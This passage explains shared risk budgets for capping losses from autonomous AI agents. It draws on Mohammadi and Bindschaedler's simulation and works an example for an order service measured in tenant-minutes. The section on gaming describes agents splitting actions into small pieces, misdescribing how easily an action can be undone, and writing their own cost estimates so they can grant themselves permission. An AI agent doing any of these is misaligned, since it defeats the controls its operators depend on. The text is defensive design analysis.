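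Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget. Before each purchase, a program outside the agents estimates the loss that would remain after any recovery, adds it to a running total, and blocks the purchase if the total would exceed the limit. With the budget, exposure stayed at about half the limit, regardless of the number of agents. The budget also let through only 14 per cent of the buying during the price alert. Stopping the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well, since exposure still reached 2.2 times the limit when there was a delay in noticing the losses.

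Other designs use the same idea. *Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps a running total of blast radius as agents delegate work to one another, and updates it before each action. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) prices each action and deducts that amount from a reserve. If the reserve is too small, the system chooses a safer action or asks a human.

The order service could use a monthly budget of expected tenant-minutes. Its 2,000 tenants have 86.4 million tenant-minutes in a 30-day month, and the company might allow the agent's mistakes to use up 0.01 per cent of them, or 8,640. If the agent is wrong 3 per cent of the time, each promotion is charged

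0.03 × 36,000 = 1,080 tenant-minutes.

The agent can then make eight promotions a month without asking. Draining a cell or reverting a setting would also count against this budget, each by its own amount, so the agent couldn't avoid the limit by switching between types of action.

A budget based on expected values doesn't limit the losses in a bad month. There is a 22 per cent chance that at least one of the eight promotions is wrong, and a single mistake uses up 36,000 tenant-minutes, more than four months' budget. After a real mistake, the company should deduct the tenant-minutes actually lost. The agent would then have to ask before acting until someone has found out what went wrong. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead deduct the amount for a bad outcome rather than an average one, which protects better against rare losses but uses up the budget sooner.

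Once the budget runs out, each fault causes 1,500 tenant-minutes of waiting, whereas letting the agent act would average only 1,125. The company accepts the extra 375 to limit how much it depends on its estimate of the agent's error rate. Eight promotions in a month would also be a good reason to look for an underlying problem with the database.

### Scores can be gamed

Any limit based on a score gives agents, and the people who run them, a reason to make the score look better. An agent could split one large action into several small ones, or describe an action as easier to undo than it is. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass each check on its own. The shared budget let through only $459,000 because it counted the total amount, not the number of pieces.

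Mohammadi and Bindschaedler prevent false descriptions by having a trusted program work out each action's type from the tool and the request. If the program doesn't recognise the action, it assigns the highest cost that could apply. The order service's gateway should likewise count the tenants itself and take the undo cost from the drill record, because an agent that can write its own estimate of U can also grant itself permission.

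Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that losses could still exceed the budget when the listed types were wrong or when one event triggered many losses together. In the order service, a false database alert might lead the agent to drain several cells within a minute, and the remaining cells might be too small for the traffic. The price of a drain should therefore rise with each cell that is already empty.

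People can distort the numbers without breaking any rule. If the team held all its drills at night, it would report an undo time of 47 minutes and a threshold of 7.4 per cent, although the right threshold for a busy lunchtime is 1.1 per cent. Stopping slow drills early and leaving them out of the record would have a similar effect. Someone who gains nothing from the agent's freedom should choose the drill times and keep the record.
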